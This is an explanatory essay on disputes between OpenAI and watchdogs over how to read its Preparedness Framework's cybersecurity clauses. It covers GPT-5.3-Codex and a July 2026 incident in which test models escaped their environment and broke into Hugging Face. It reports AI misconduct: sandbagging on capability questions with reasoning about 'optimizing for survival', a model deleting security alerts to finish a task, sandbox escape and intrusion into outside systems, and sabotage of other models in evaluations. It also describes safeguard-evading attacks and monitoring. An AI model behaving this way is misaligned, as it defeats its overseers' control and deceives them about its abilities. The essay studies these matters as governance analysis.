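# Disputes between AI developers and outside monitors over what safety frameworks require

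## What do AI developers' safety frameworks promise, and who checks them?

A safety framework is a document in which a developer of advanced AI describes levels of ability that it would consider dangerous in a model, such as the ability to help an amateur make a biological weapon, and commits to particular safeguards once a model reaches them. OpenAI calls its document the Preparedness Framework, and Anthropic calls its own the Responsible Scaling Policy. Google has a Frontier Safety Framework, and xAI published a Risk Management Framework. The companies wrote these documents themselves, and they mostly judge their own compliance. In 2025 and 2026 outside readers contested several of those judgements, and some of the disputes were about what a phrase in the text required.

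### How the frameworks arose

Anthropic published the first version of its policy in September 2023, and OpenAI (2023) followed on 18 December with a beta version of the Preparedness Framework, which it called a "living document". In May 2024, sixteen companies, among them Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu.ai, agreed to the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each promised to publish a framework before the next summit, in France. They also promised to set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable unless mitigated, to explain how they had chosen those thresholds, and "in the extreme" not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not keep below them. The commitments were voluntary, and signatories could change their approach if they gave their reasons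 in public. According to a note at the end of the text, it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached", but the note does not specify who should be able to do so. The companies promised only to explain "how, if at all" outsiders take part in checking their adherence.

Legislators then built on the companies' own frameworks. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI places similar duties on its signatories. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Brittney Gallagher, a critic at the watchdog group the Midas Project, objects that these laws attach consequences to violations but let developers decide what their frameworks say and check their own compliance. The laws do start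 from the developer's own text, so a dispute over that text can now have legal weight. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to explain how its practices fit the Californian and European rules. It says the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of OpenAI's approach.

### The parts of a framework

All safety frameworks set thresholds in advance for when a model needs closer inspection and, in some cases, stronger safeguards, according to the *FMF Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. A developer also needs an evaluation to find out whether a model has reached a threshold, a safeguard that is required once it has, and someone with the authority to decide.

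The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has all four. OpenAI tracks three areas of capability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up AI research. The framework counts only "severe harm", which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Each area has two capability thresholds, High and Critical. According to the accompanying announcement, OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model at High could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, while a model at Critical could introduce unprecedented new ones. OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before it deploys a High model. A Critical model needs such safeguards while it is still under development.

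OpenAI staff run automated tests on a model and compare the results with scores, chosen in advance, that suggest a threshold may be near. They can add slower studies with human experts. The results go into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of OpenAI leaders, which considers them alongside other evidence, so a high score does not decide the matter by itself. If safeguards are required, staff also write a Safeguards Report, which lists how the harm could occur, the measures against each possibility, the evidence that those measures work, and the remaining risk. The group then recommends for or against deployment.

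OpenAI's chief executive, or a designee, makes the final decision. That person also appoints the members of the Safety Advisory Group and may decide without waiting for them. A board committee can review the decision, and the full board may reverse it. All of these people are part of OpenAI. The Safety Advisory Group decides whether the framework covers a model when that is unclear. The framework has no similar rule for settling what a safeguard clause means, although the chief executive's power over final decisions comes close to one.

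This text was still in use late in 2026, though perhaps not for much longer. In August, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework and would involve outside organisations (The Next Web, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, 2026). In November, it was still rating models by the same levels (for example, CNA, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*).

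### An example: the High threshold for biology

OpenAI rates a model High in biology if it can give a novice, meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background, meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat. The help must also be "counterfactual", meaning that OpenAI measures it against what the same person could have done with the tools of 2021. OpenAI must protect a High model with security controls that meet a stated standard, and it must have safeguards against misuse in place before releasing the model outside the company.

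In *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (June 2025), OpenAI warned that its coming models would probably reach this level. It conceded in the same post that its assessments rested on "hard-to-test assumptions" about how someone would make a weapon. A month later it released ChatGPT agent, which browses the web and carries out tasks for its user.

OpenAI's system card for ChatGPT Agent (the safety report that a developer publishes with a model) reports mixed test results. On 108 questions about faulty laboratory protocols, the agent did better than earlier OpenAI models but stayed below the median expert score of 42%. On a set of virology problems, it did not improve on its predecessors. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, gave it ten questions that required long literature searches, and it answered four correctly, compared with an average of 1.5 for OpenAI's earlier model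 o3. Seven invited experts rated its knowledge close to a specialist's, but thought that an inexperienced user would still need practical laboratory skill and that the model's mistakes could set back even a semi-experienced user by months.

OpenAI concluded that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model had crossed the threshold. It still treated the model as High, as the Safety Advisory Group recommended, because earlier models were already "on the cusp" and small gains add up.

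OpenAI then had to put the safeguards in place. It trained the model to refuse help with weapons and placed two automated monitors over all of its traffic, one to pick out biology and one to judge whether the content was dangerous. On deliberately difficult examples, the second monitor caught about 84% of what it should have caught. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found seven universal attacks (reusable ways of getting round the safeguards), which OpenAI patched. OpenAI also quizzed people from outside the field on producing anthrax and abrin, a plant toxin, some with the agent's help and some without it. With the agent, average scores were higher on abrin (50.5% against 44.7%) and slightly lower on anthrax (36.9% against 37.8%). OpenAI found these results somewhat reassuring, but it had designed the trial to detect only a large effect, so it could easily have missed a modest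 benefit to novices.

The Safety Advisory Group found the safeguards sufficient. OpenAI acknowledged that someone might discover a new universal attack after release, but argued that such attacks would be hard to find, that it would ban users who sought dangerous content, and that it could respond quickly. According to *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards*, an independent analysis, the safeguards were "load-bearing" for the first time, meaning that the case for release rested on them rather than on the model's lack of ability. Such cases have since become common. By May 2026, OpenAI was treating even an Instant model as High in both biology and cybersecurity, according to its *GPT-5.5 Instant*.

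This procedure depends heavily on the words "meaningful" and "sufficiently", for which OpenAI gives no measure. When the text came out, the independent researcher Zach Stein-Perlman argued in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the framework "isn't much of a commitment", because its sections on safeguards contain nothing about the level of assurance. His criticism seems right about how safe is safe enough. It is less fair to the rest of the text, because OpenAI did commit to having certain kinds of safeguard in place before certain kinds of release, and an outsider can ask whether it did.

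### Who reads a framework, and what they can see

The staff who apply the framework run the tests and write the reports, and other employees see less. Under OpenAI's rules, any employee may request a summary of the test results and of the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive material, and may report a suspected violation through an internal channel. The group reviews both reports in full, and the board committee can request them. In July 2026, according to The Next Web, OpenAI dissolved the preparedness team that had been responsible for the framework, so the people who now apply it may not be the ones who remember why a given sentence was written.

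Outside testers can use the model but depend on the developer for the version they test. While SecureBio was examining ChatGPT agent, the system apparently began to answer after one short step of reasoning instead of long chains of searches, and its scores on two sets of questions dropped below those of o3. Governments can see somewhat more. OpenAI gave the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute early access to prototypes and supplied the queries for testing them. The British institute also saw the monitors' chains of reasoning and the text of OpenAI's content policy, neither of which is public.

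Watchdogs work from what the companies publish. The Midas Project records changes to safety policies, and what it regards as violations of them, on a dashboard called Watchtower. It also compares a company's framework with the system card for a new model and asks the company about any apparent mismatch. Encode, an advocacy group that campaigned for SB 53, relies on the same public documents. Others compare the developers with one another. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) says that OpenAI had not explained how it defined its thresholds, which the signatories at Seoul had promised to do. Independent researchers such as Stein-Perlman, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz and former OpenAI employee Steven Adler publish their own close readings.

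Neither these monitors nor the public can see the safeguards report. For ChatGPT agent, OpenAI published a summary that left out details that might help an attacker, and the framework also allows it to redact material to protect intellectual property. Some of this secrecy is hard to object to, since a full description of a monitoring system would help people evade it. But outsiders who doubt that a risk has been "sufficiently" minimised cannot examine the evidence the Safety Advisory Group relied on. They can read the full framework, which may be one reason so much of the argument has been about its wording.

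### Three kinds of disagreement

A person who accuses a developer of breaking its framework may be disputing what the words mean, what the facts are, or how the developer used its discretion. Critics of OpenAI's decision on ChatGPT agent could make any of these complaints. One might hold that saving a novice a few days' reading counts as "meaningful" help, where OpenAI had something more in mind. Another might accept OpenAI's sense of the word but believe that novices gain more from the agent than the quizzes showed. A third might agree with OpenAI on both points but think that, with the evidence inconclusive, it should have waited for a better trial before release. The framework leaves that choice to OpenAI, so the third critic's complaint is that OpenAI chose badly.

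There are real cases of all three. OpenAI and its critics disagree about wording in the case of GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model from February 2026. They dispute whether a High rating in cybersecurity was enough to require safeguards against misalignment (measures against harm that a model causes by acting against its developer's intentions), or whether the model also had to be able to carry out long operations without human direction. The dispute with Google was about a fact. The company told the Midas Project that a new version of its Deep Think mode ran on a model it had already evaluated, but Gallagher suspects that it ran on a new one. The third case concerns discretion. NTI's *Risky Business*, from a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised OpenAI for classing ChatGPT agent as High without proof, and a reader who found the precaution excessive would be disputing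 the same judgement.

More testing can settle a disagreement about facts. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it "cannot rule out" Critical cyber capabilities in its model Astra. By 1 September it had run more evaluations and, in *Path to Astra*, placed the model at that level. Settling a disagreement about a developer's discretion requires a standard of good judgement, and the field has not agreed on one. The experts who took part in Oxford's *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) were divided even on what a company should do after a breach.

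Neither remedy resolves a disagreement over what a framework's words mean. A developer's staff may have intended a sentence to impose one requirement, while informed outsiders who read it carefully took it to impose another. The staff can say they know what they meant, but the outsiders can reply that OpenAI wrote of accountability so that "the public, governments, and our industry peers can trust in our adherence", and that nobody can rely on an intention that the text does not convey. Does the drafter's intention determine what the developer promised, does the reader's reasonable understanding, or is neither enough alone?

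## Did OpenAI's framework require safeguards against misalignment for GPT-5.3-Codex?

On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI wrote in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) that it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the High threshold. But the model had passed the marks on all three tests that OpenAI uses as warning signs, so the company could not rule out High capability and was "activating the associated safeguards" as a precaution.

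The safeguards OpenAI described were mostly against misuse. It trained the model to refuse harmful requests, monitored conversations for signs of an attack, and required frequent users of the riskier functions to prove their identity. The Preparedness Framework also lists safeguards against misalignment for models that are High in cybersecurity. In a note near the end of the system card, OpenAI explained why it thought these did not apply. It had "recently realized" that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and could suggest that High cyber capability alone required them for internal use. Its "intended meaning" was that a model needs them only if it also has long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a series of actions long enough to cause severe harm without human direction. OpenAI had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had this ability. It promised to clarify this requirement in future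 versions of the framework.

The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its framework and thereby violating SB 53. Five days after the release, Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the group argued the High rating required the safeguards whether or not the model was autonomous. The group also said that OpenAI could not show that the model lacked autonomy, and that a company with unclear rules should clarify them before a release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, had also read the documents and wrote that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me". An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company was confident it had complied with the law. The spokesperson said that the model "did not demonstrate long-range autonomy capabilities" in proxy tests, and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed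 this.

OpenAI and its critics disagree about whether the framework requires safeguards against misalignment only for models with long-range autonomy, and about whether GPT-5.3-Codex had that autonomy. OpenAI could have read the framework correctly and still have broken its commitment, if the model was more autonomous than its staff believed. It could also have misread the framework even if the model had no such autonomy.

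### The wording of the clause

The disputed clause is in a table of the capabilities that OpenAI tracks. For each capability threshold, OpenAI describes the severe harm that could follow and the safeguards it will apply. At the High level, the entries come to this:

| Area | Harm that could follow | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | More frequent attacks by non-state groups with known agents | Security controls; safeguards against misuse before external deployment |
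| Cybersecurity | More, and more automated, cyberattacks; with long-range autonomy, a model that gets past OpenAI's own controls | Security controls; safeguards against misuse for external deployment; safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal deployment; work on cyberdefence policies and tools |
| AI self-improvement | The beginnings of an acceleration in AI research | Security controls |

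The dispute is about the second cybersecurity harm. A model skilled at finding and exploiting software weaknesses might use that skill on the systems that contain it. OpenAI wrote that a model that could bypass its sandboxes (closed environments in which a model runs) or its monitoring could, in conjunction with a "Long-range Autonomy capability", compromise the company's ability to deal with every other risk. OpenAI did not mention autonomy in the safeguards column, where it wrote "Require safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" for "large-scale internal deployment" and referred to an appendix for the details.

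The clause therefore covers the use of a model inside OpenAI, where it may have access to the company's code and research, and is not triggered by release to customers. OpenAI does not define "large-scale", but it has not argued in its defence that its internal use was small. OpenAI says it monitored all internal use of Codex in standard set-ups. The launch announcement, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding* (2026), says that OpenAI staff also used early versions of the model to debug the model's own training and manage its deployment. If OpenAI had a duty to have safeguards, that duty may well have begun before the public release.

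### Is High cyber capability enough by itself?

The Midas Project reads the framework as requiring OpenAI to apply every safeguard in a row once a model reaches that row's threshold. On this reading, the description of the harm explains why OpenAI worries about such a model but adds no condition. The sentence that introduces the table supports this reading, because OpenAI promises in it to set out thresholds, risks and "safeguards for those thresholds", which ties the safeguards to the capability.

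OpenAI also wrote conditions into the safeguards column, which requires safeguards against misuse for external deployment and safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal deployment. If OpenAI had wanted to limit the misalignment requirement to autonomous models, a reader would expect to find that limit there too.

Another argument comes from a separate table of "Research Categories", which are capabilities that OpenAI studies but does not formally track, either because it cannot yet measure them rigorously or because they are dangerous mainly through their effect on other safeguards. In the row for long-range autonomy, OpenAI wrote that it will require a misalignment safeguards report if a model is High or Critical in any tracked area. This already covers a model that combines long-range autonomy with High cyber capability. If the cybersecurity clause applied only to such models,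 it would add little, and OpenAI would have had no obvious reason to single out cybersecurity.

That argument is good but not decisive. The row on autonomy is under the heading "Potential response", and OpenAI added that it would decide how autonomy should affect its governance as the category matures. The response it lists is also a report, whereas the cybersecurity clause calls for safeguards that meet a standard. OpenAI might have wanted a firm rule for cybersecurity and a tentative one for everything else, with autonomy as a condition of both.

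OpenAI's reading is harder to reconcile with its reason for making long-range autonomy a research category. The previous version of the framework formally tracked autonomy, but in April 2025 OpenAI moved it to the research list because it thought the threat models were too immature for the scrutiny that tracked capabilities receive. If the framework required safeguards against misalignment only after there was evidence of long-range autonomy, the requirement would depend on a test that OpenAI had not yet developed. In the meantime, a model could become very good at defeating security systems without the framework requiring any particular measures to protect OpenAI's own.

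### What can be said for OpenAI's reading?

Mowshowitz wrote after the release that he had seen no credible argument that OpenAI might not be in violation. OpenAI did little to provide one. In the system card, it stated what it had meant but did not explain how a reader could have got that meaning from the framework's text. Still, the framework could support a reasonable defence.

OpenAI headed the last column "Risk-specific safeguard guidelines", and the safeguards correspond to the harms listed beside them. In the cybersecurity row, safeguards against misuse address the increase in cyberattacks, and safeguards against misalignment address the possibility that a model will get past OpenAI's controls. The biology row does not mention a model acting against its developer, and it lists no safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI says the danger from a model that gets past its controls arises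 in conjunction with long-range autonomy, so it is fair to infer that the safeguards against misalignment are meant for models with that autonomy.

The framework's procedure for choosing safeguards also gives OpenAI's position some support. For each deployment, staff identify the plausible ways the harm could occur and then look for safeguards against each. If a model loses track of its task after an hour and needs a person to correct it, there may be no plausible way for it to break out of a sandbox, hide what it has done and carry out a long plan. Elaborate monitoring would then guard against an implausible harm, which is a reason to doubt that OpenAI had promised such monitoring.

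The weakness of this defence is that a safeguard can address a harm before all the conditions for that harm are present. Safeguards against biological misuse exist because of terrorists, but OpenAI must have them in place as soon as a model reaches High capability, whether or not a terrorist has an account. The comparison is not exact, because a terrorist may turn up at any time, while a model either has an ability or lacks it. But OpenAI may not know whether the model has the ability, and its procedure covers plausible routes to harm, so a route can count before anyone has proved that the model can take it.

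OpenAI seems to have recognised this. In the system card, it wrote that when models reach High cyber capability, internal deployment "becomes a meaningful surface to consider", because the capability can remove a bottleneck that had kept certain risks from materialising. It added that a model inclined to copy itself out of the company or sabotage research could plausibly succeed if it also had long-range autonomy. OpenAI's staff had to examine how autonomous GPT-5.3-Codex was before setting that possibility aside. The procedure for choosing safeguards therefore supports OpenAI's position less than it first appears to, because it allows staff to rule out a route to harm only after they have considered it.

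### A safeguards report in any case

The framework provides a document in which to record that work, the safeguards report. For harms caused by a misaligned model, OpenAI gives five claims that the report could try to establish:

- The model lacks the ability to act autonomously.
- It applies human values consistently, even in new situations.
- It follows instructions reliably, and those instructions rule out the harm.
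- Human and automated oversight would detect and stop the harm.
- The system around the model gives it no means to carry out the harm.

One or more of these claims must cover every plausible route to severe harm. OpenAI thus treats lack of autonomy as a way to meet the requirement for safeguards against misalignment. In the appendix, it notes that this claim requires no safeguards as such, since it concerns capability. As evidence, it suggests an evaluation of long-range autonomy showing that the model "cannot act autonomously" in the way the threat model describes.

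This suggests a reading that neither OpenAI nor its critics put forward in their public exchange. Under this reading, once a model is High in cybersecurity and is used internally at large scale, OpenAI must produce a safeguards report that addresses misalignment. The report may argue that the model is not autonomous enough to be dangerous. If the Safety Advisory Group is satisfied, OpenAI does not have to add further safeguards.

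This reading gives each part of the text a purpose. The High rating triggers the duty, as the safeguards column suggests. The words about autonomy in the neighbouring column describe how the harm would happen, and so indicate what the report should cover. This reading also explains why the five claims include lack of autonomy. If safeguards against misalignment were required only for models with long-range autonomy, OpenAI would have little reason to show that a model lacked it. The claim would also be pointless if safeguards were required regardless of what a report established.

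OpenAI could reply that the claim is useful when staff suspect that a model is autonomous and closer testing shows that it isn't. It could add that the five claims are illustrations, since the framework warns against treating its examples as a definitive checklist. Both points are fair, but the test results below suggest that GPT-5.3-Codex can reasonably be described as a model that OpenAI suspects is autonomous and has not yet shown otherwise.

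The row on long-range autonomy most likely applies only to models with that capability. Other rows in the same table make sense only if a model has the capability in question. For models that undermine safeguards, for example, OpenAI says that its case for safety must be robust to "the discovered capability". Taken literally, the autonomy row would require a misalignment safeguards report for any model rated High in any tracked area, autonomous or not, and OpenAI would have owed one for ChatGPT agent in July 2025 because of its biology rating. On the narrower reading, the row requires a report for autonomous models rated High in biology or self-improvement. Models rated High in cybersecurity already need one, whether or not they are autonomous.

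The cybersecurity clause calls for "safeguards", so it is still awkward to say that a model can meet it with none, by being unable to do harm. But the awkwardness comes from OpenAI, which wrote "Not applicable" in the appendix where the safeguards supporting lack of autonomy would go.

If this is the right reading, OpenAI's task was easier than the Midas Project implied. OpenAI could have argued that the model's values were good enough, rather than resting its case only on autonomy. Under the framework's appendix, acceptable evidence for this includes monitoring of past deployments that reveals no significant failures. OpenAI had been monitoring internal use for five months and thought the results suggested a low propensity for misalignment. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, likewise found that GPT-5.3-Codex rarely concealed or misrepresented information. But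 it also found that the model sometimes deliberately underperformed on questions about its capabilities, and that in some of these cases it reasoned about "optimizing for survival" by avoiding restrictions on its deployment.

Critics might not have accepted such a case. Zach Stein-Perlman had already objected to this type of evidence in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, because a scheming model could behave well in tests and do something catastrophic later. But he was objecting to OpenAI's standard itself, and a report could still have met that standard.

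OpenAI gives no sign of having written a safeguards report on misalignment. It describes its published account of the cyber safeguards as a summary of its internal safeguards report, and the threats and measures in that summary concern misuse. It also concedes that its internal monitoring would not have been enough, because the system reviews the model's activity after the fact and so does not prevent harm "in the way that would be adequate for a Safeguards Report" on internal deployment. This rules out relying on oversight alone but leaves the other claims open. On the framework's text, OpenAI's most likely breach was failing to make and record a case for safety that it might have been able to make. This failing is less dramatic than deploying a dangerous model without protection, but it matters because OpenAI would have had to state in a report which claim it was relying on and what evidence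 it had.

### How did readers take the clause before the dispute?

At least two commentators had explained the clause in 2025, before anyone was arguing about a particular model. Stein-Perlman wrote in April that High cyber capability "probably" triggers safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal deployment. He added in a footnote that the safeguards might apply only if the model also had long-range autonomy, and that "it's not clear". Later in the piece he suggested that autonomy might be the crucial capability, but he wrote in his summary that only cyber capability clearly triggered the safeguards.

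In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* (2025), Mowshowitz wrote that for cybersecurity "you need the C.2 requirements against misalignment", referring to the appendix with the five claims. He did not mention an autonomy condition. He was puzzled that OpenAI had not demanded the same for biology and self-improvement, given that OpenAI says at the start of the appendix that several of the tracked capabilities pose risks from misalignment.

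In February 2026, Mowshowitz called the passage unambiguous and said that OpenAI appeared to have violated its framework. He had read the passage the same way in earlier commentary, so he did not invent this reading to criticise the release. He also reported that Steven Adler had investigated separately and found the company's explanations unconvincing. Gallagher, writing for the Midas Project, cites both men as concluding that the language was unambiguous.

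That conclusion is too strong. Stein-Perlman had no reason to make excuses for OpenAI, which he describes in the same piece as very untrustworthy on safety. If he saw a possible autonomy condition in the text, the text left room for doubt. Mowshowitz doesn't mention such a condition, but this is weaker evidence because he may not have considered the question. Two commentators are also a small sample, and both usually read OpenAI critically.

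But Stein-Perlman's footnote does not help OpenAI much either. The company said it had "recently realized" that the wording was unclear, although a critic had pointed this out publicly ten months earlier. In November 2025, OpenAI's system card for an earlier coding model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, also predicted that its models would cross the High threshold for cybersecurity "in the near future". OpenAI should have checked then what the framework would require when they did. Because it explained itself only in the document that announced the release, outsiders could not easily tell whether it had long held the intention it described or was using it as a new excuse. The texts alone cannot show whether that intention would settle the matter even if it was genuine.

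### Did the model have long-range autonomy?

OpenAI's claim that it complied depends both on its reading of the clause and on GPT-5.3-Codex lacking long-range autonomy. Under OpenAI's demanding definition, a model has such autonomy only if it can carry out a High-level threat, such as a cyberattack, without help, including deceiving people to get access if the plan requires it.

OpenAI admits that it has no robust evaluations for long-range autonomy and no threshold for deciding that a model has it. It relied on proxies, and gives TerminalBench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, as an example. According to Mowshowitz, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 77.3% on the second version of the benchmark, compared with 64% for its predecessor. Without a threshold set beforehand, a score of 77.3% cannot show that a model lacks long-range autonomy. The Midas Project had a similar worry because, as Nolan relates,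 OpenAI's previous, less capable model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

The system card contains much other evidence on both sides. In OpenAI's Cyber Range, a model must plan and carry out a complete attack on a simulated network. GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded at least once in 12 of the 15 scenarios, compared with eight for its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex. In one scenario it kept control of a machine over unreliable connections, which took long stretches of trial and error. In another, it set off so many alarms that the system stopped it from finishing. It then found a key in a log file, used it to get into the alarm system, deleted the alerts and completed the task. The model had exploited an unintended flaw in the test, which OpenAI fixed, and it was supposed to be evading defences. Yet OpenAI's framework reflects a fear that a model might one day get past the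 company's own monitoring. OpenAI itself wrote that the results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy".

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested GPT-5.3-Codex before release. According to OpenAI, the testers saw the model make meaningful progress on difficult cyber tasks for tens of hours, and it was still finding new results after processing 50 million tokens, the word fragments in which a model reads and writes. It could continue for so long because it repeatedly condensed the record of its work, a technique called compaction. These results make it hard to argue that the model lacked autonomy on the grounds that it could not keep working.

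The definition requires more than endurance, though. The government's specialists used the model to look for unknown bugs in software, and OpenAI does not say how much they steered it. Finding bugs for tens of hours is also different from completing an attack. A model with long-range autonomy would have to choose its targets, recover from setbacks, avoid detection and perhaps deceive people, without help. OpenAI's summary does not describe GPT-5.3-Codex doing this, but it is too short to rule out that the model could.

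Other tests showed clear limits. Irregular, a security company, ran the model on CyScenarioBench, which tests whether a model can plan and carry out a multi-stage cyber operation under realistic constraints, and the model solved none of the challenges. In Irregular's other tests, it often asked for hints or gave up, contrary to its instructions, and the testers had to get it going again. The model also failed the hardest Cyber Range scenarios on evading defences. The simulated networks were easier than real ones, with fewer distractions and no defenders to notice an intruder and respond. These results are good evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex could not yet run a serious cyberattack from start to finish by itself.

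Apollo's results are less reassuring. Its testers instructed the model to sabotage other AI models, for instance by inserting a hidden flaw during training. It scored 0.88 out of 1, compared with 0.75 for GPT-5.2, and did substantially better than human experts. The tasks were short and the model was following instructions, so the results are weak evidence about long-range autonomy. The tests also did not measure whether the model could hide the sabotage from people watching for it. Apollo nevertheless warned that the gains might reduce confidence in safety arguments that rely mainly on what a model cannot do, such as the argument that it lacks long-range autonomy.

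The tests make it more likely than not that GPT-5.3-Codex fell short of OpenAI's definition, but they do not establish that it did. OpenAI also lacked definitive evidence about the model's cyber capability, and it treated the model as High in that area because it could not rule the capability out. On autonomy, it drew the opposite conclusion from a similar uncertainty.

Mowshowitz bases a second argument against OpenAI on this. He says that even if the duty depends on autonomy, a developer that cannot rule out a High level of autonomy must treat the model as High. Calvin made a related point when the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown criticised Anthropic for the ad hoc way it had decided to release one of its models. Calvin thought the criticism valid, but asked why it did not apply at least equally to OpenAI's judgement about autonomy.

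This seems right as policy, but the framework contains no such rule for long-range autonomy. OpenAI defined High and Critical levels only for the capabilities it formally tracks. In 2025, Mowshowitz urged OpenAI to define both levels for the research categories too, and to treat a model as High whenever the company suspected it might be. OpenAI did not adopt the proposal, so he cannot easily hold the company to it.

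The answer therefore depends on how the clause treats autonomy. If long-range autonomy is a condition of the duty, as OpenAI maintains, the framework does not specify how sure the company must be that a model lacks it, and OpenAI could rely on proxy tests and its experts' judgement. If lack of autonomy is instead a claim to establish in a safeguards report, OpenAI had to produce evidence for it. The framework's appendix suggests an evaluation showing that the model cannot act autonomously, but OpenAI said it had no robust evaluation of that ability.

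## When is a model "Critical", and what does "halt further development" demand?

The next dispute concerned Critical, the higher of OpenAI's two thresholds. In July 2026, two OpenAI models that were being tested for hacking ability, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype, escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models were responsible.

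OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol High in cybersecurity, but several outside readers thought the break-in looked like the work of a Critical model. OpenAI had promised to "halt further development" at that level until it had specified matching safeguards. It did not announce a Critical rating for either model. Six weeks later, it gave that rating to a different model, Astra, after pausing only part of Astra's development.

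### The two conditions for Critical

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model is Critical in cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions. The exploit condition is that the model, with suitable tools but "without human intervention", can find zero-days (flaws that the software's maintainers do not yet know about) and write working exploits for them, "of all severity levels", in "many hardened real-world critical systems". The attack condition is that the model can plan and carry out "end-to-end novel strategies" for attacking "hardened targets" when its user supplies only a broad goal.

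OpenAI does not define "many", "hardened" or "novel", so readers must infer their meaning from the surrounding text. The High threshold helps a little. A High model can automate whole operations against "reasonably hardened" targets, or automate the discovery and exploitation of "operationally relevant" flaws. A Critical model must therefore beat stronger defences, and under the attack condition its strategy must also be new. But OpenAI does not say how well protected a target must be to count as "hardened" rather than "reasonably hardened".

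Security specialists grade a flaw's severity by the damage an attacker could do with it, not by how hard it is to find. Taken literally, the phrase "of all severity levels" requires exploits at every grade, including trivial ones. OpenAI more likely meant that the model must be able to exploit even the worst flaws, but it does not say how bad those have to be.

OpenAI's description of the harm that could follow from a Critical model suggests a high threshold in one respect and a low one in another. It refers to exploits "for all software", which suggests that "many" systems means a large share of them. But its examples of what makes an operation novel are "novel zero-days or novel methods of command-and-control" (the means by which an attacker directs machines it has taken over). If one new zero-day is enough, an otherwise familiar attack could count as novel.

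A reader who favours a strict interpretation can point to OpenAI's general definition of Critical, which requires a real risk that the model opens a "qualitatively new" route to severe harm with "no ready precedent". Zach Stein-Perlman had a similar impression in 2025, writing in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the Critical cyber threshold "sounds extremely high". OpenAI also leaves itself some discretion, saying that a decision on a threshold reflects "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". That evidence ought to include real attacks, such as what two models did in July, because OpenAI's automated tests are proxies for what a model could do in the world.

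### Did the Hugging Face models qualify?

Four days after OpenAI's disclosure, Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…*, reported how several specialists interpreted the Critical threshold. Nathan Calvin of Encode said it "looks awfully like" the internal model had met the criteria. He asked whether OpenAI disputed this and whether it would have Critical-level safeguards in place before continuing. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, thought that "a plain reading" of the threshold put the models over it, because they had worked by themselves through a weekend, tried different approaches and combined several zero-days. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, said that if such an attack did not reach Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked.

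Johnston also saw how OpenAI could disagree. He thought it unclear whether the flaws met the severity requirement, and suggested that OpenAI might want more serious ones, such as a flaw that gives an attacker control of an operating system's core.

His doubt is reasonable for the exploit condition. OpenAI (2026) wrote in its disclosure that the models, with nobody directing them, had used previously unknown flaws both in its own research environment and at Hugging Face. Avcioglu (2026) reports in *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents* that they also gained root access, meaning full administrative control, to at least one of Hugging Face's production machines. But attackers can gain root access by combining lesser weaknesses, so the outcome does not show how severe each flaw was.

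The word "many" is a bigger obstacle. The models exploited flaws at OpenAI, at Hugging Face and, according to OpenAI's later technical report, at one other service. They also entered accounts on four outside services, but they used credentials that people had left exposed online, which takes no exploit. One can reply that the condition describes what a model can do, and that these models did not need to attack more systems than their task seemed to require. It is fair to infer that they could have exploited more systems, but the attacks did not show this directly.

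The attack condition fits the incident much better. The models went from a closed test environment to another company's private data, so the operation was end-to-end. OpenAI wrote in July that the incident showed advanced models could "discover and exploit novel attack paths in real-world systems". Its technical report, as quoted in The Western Journal's *OpenAI Program Escaped, Went on Hacking Spree, Exposed Other Company’s Confidential Info*, concluded that autonomous agents can "successfully attack hardened production environments". OpenAI thus described the incident using "novel" and "hardened", the two words in the attack condition that are open to interpretation, although it was not applying its framework in either passage and people in the industry use both words loosely.

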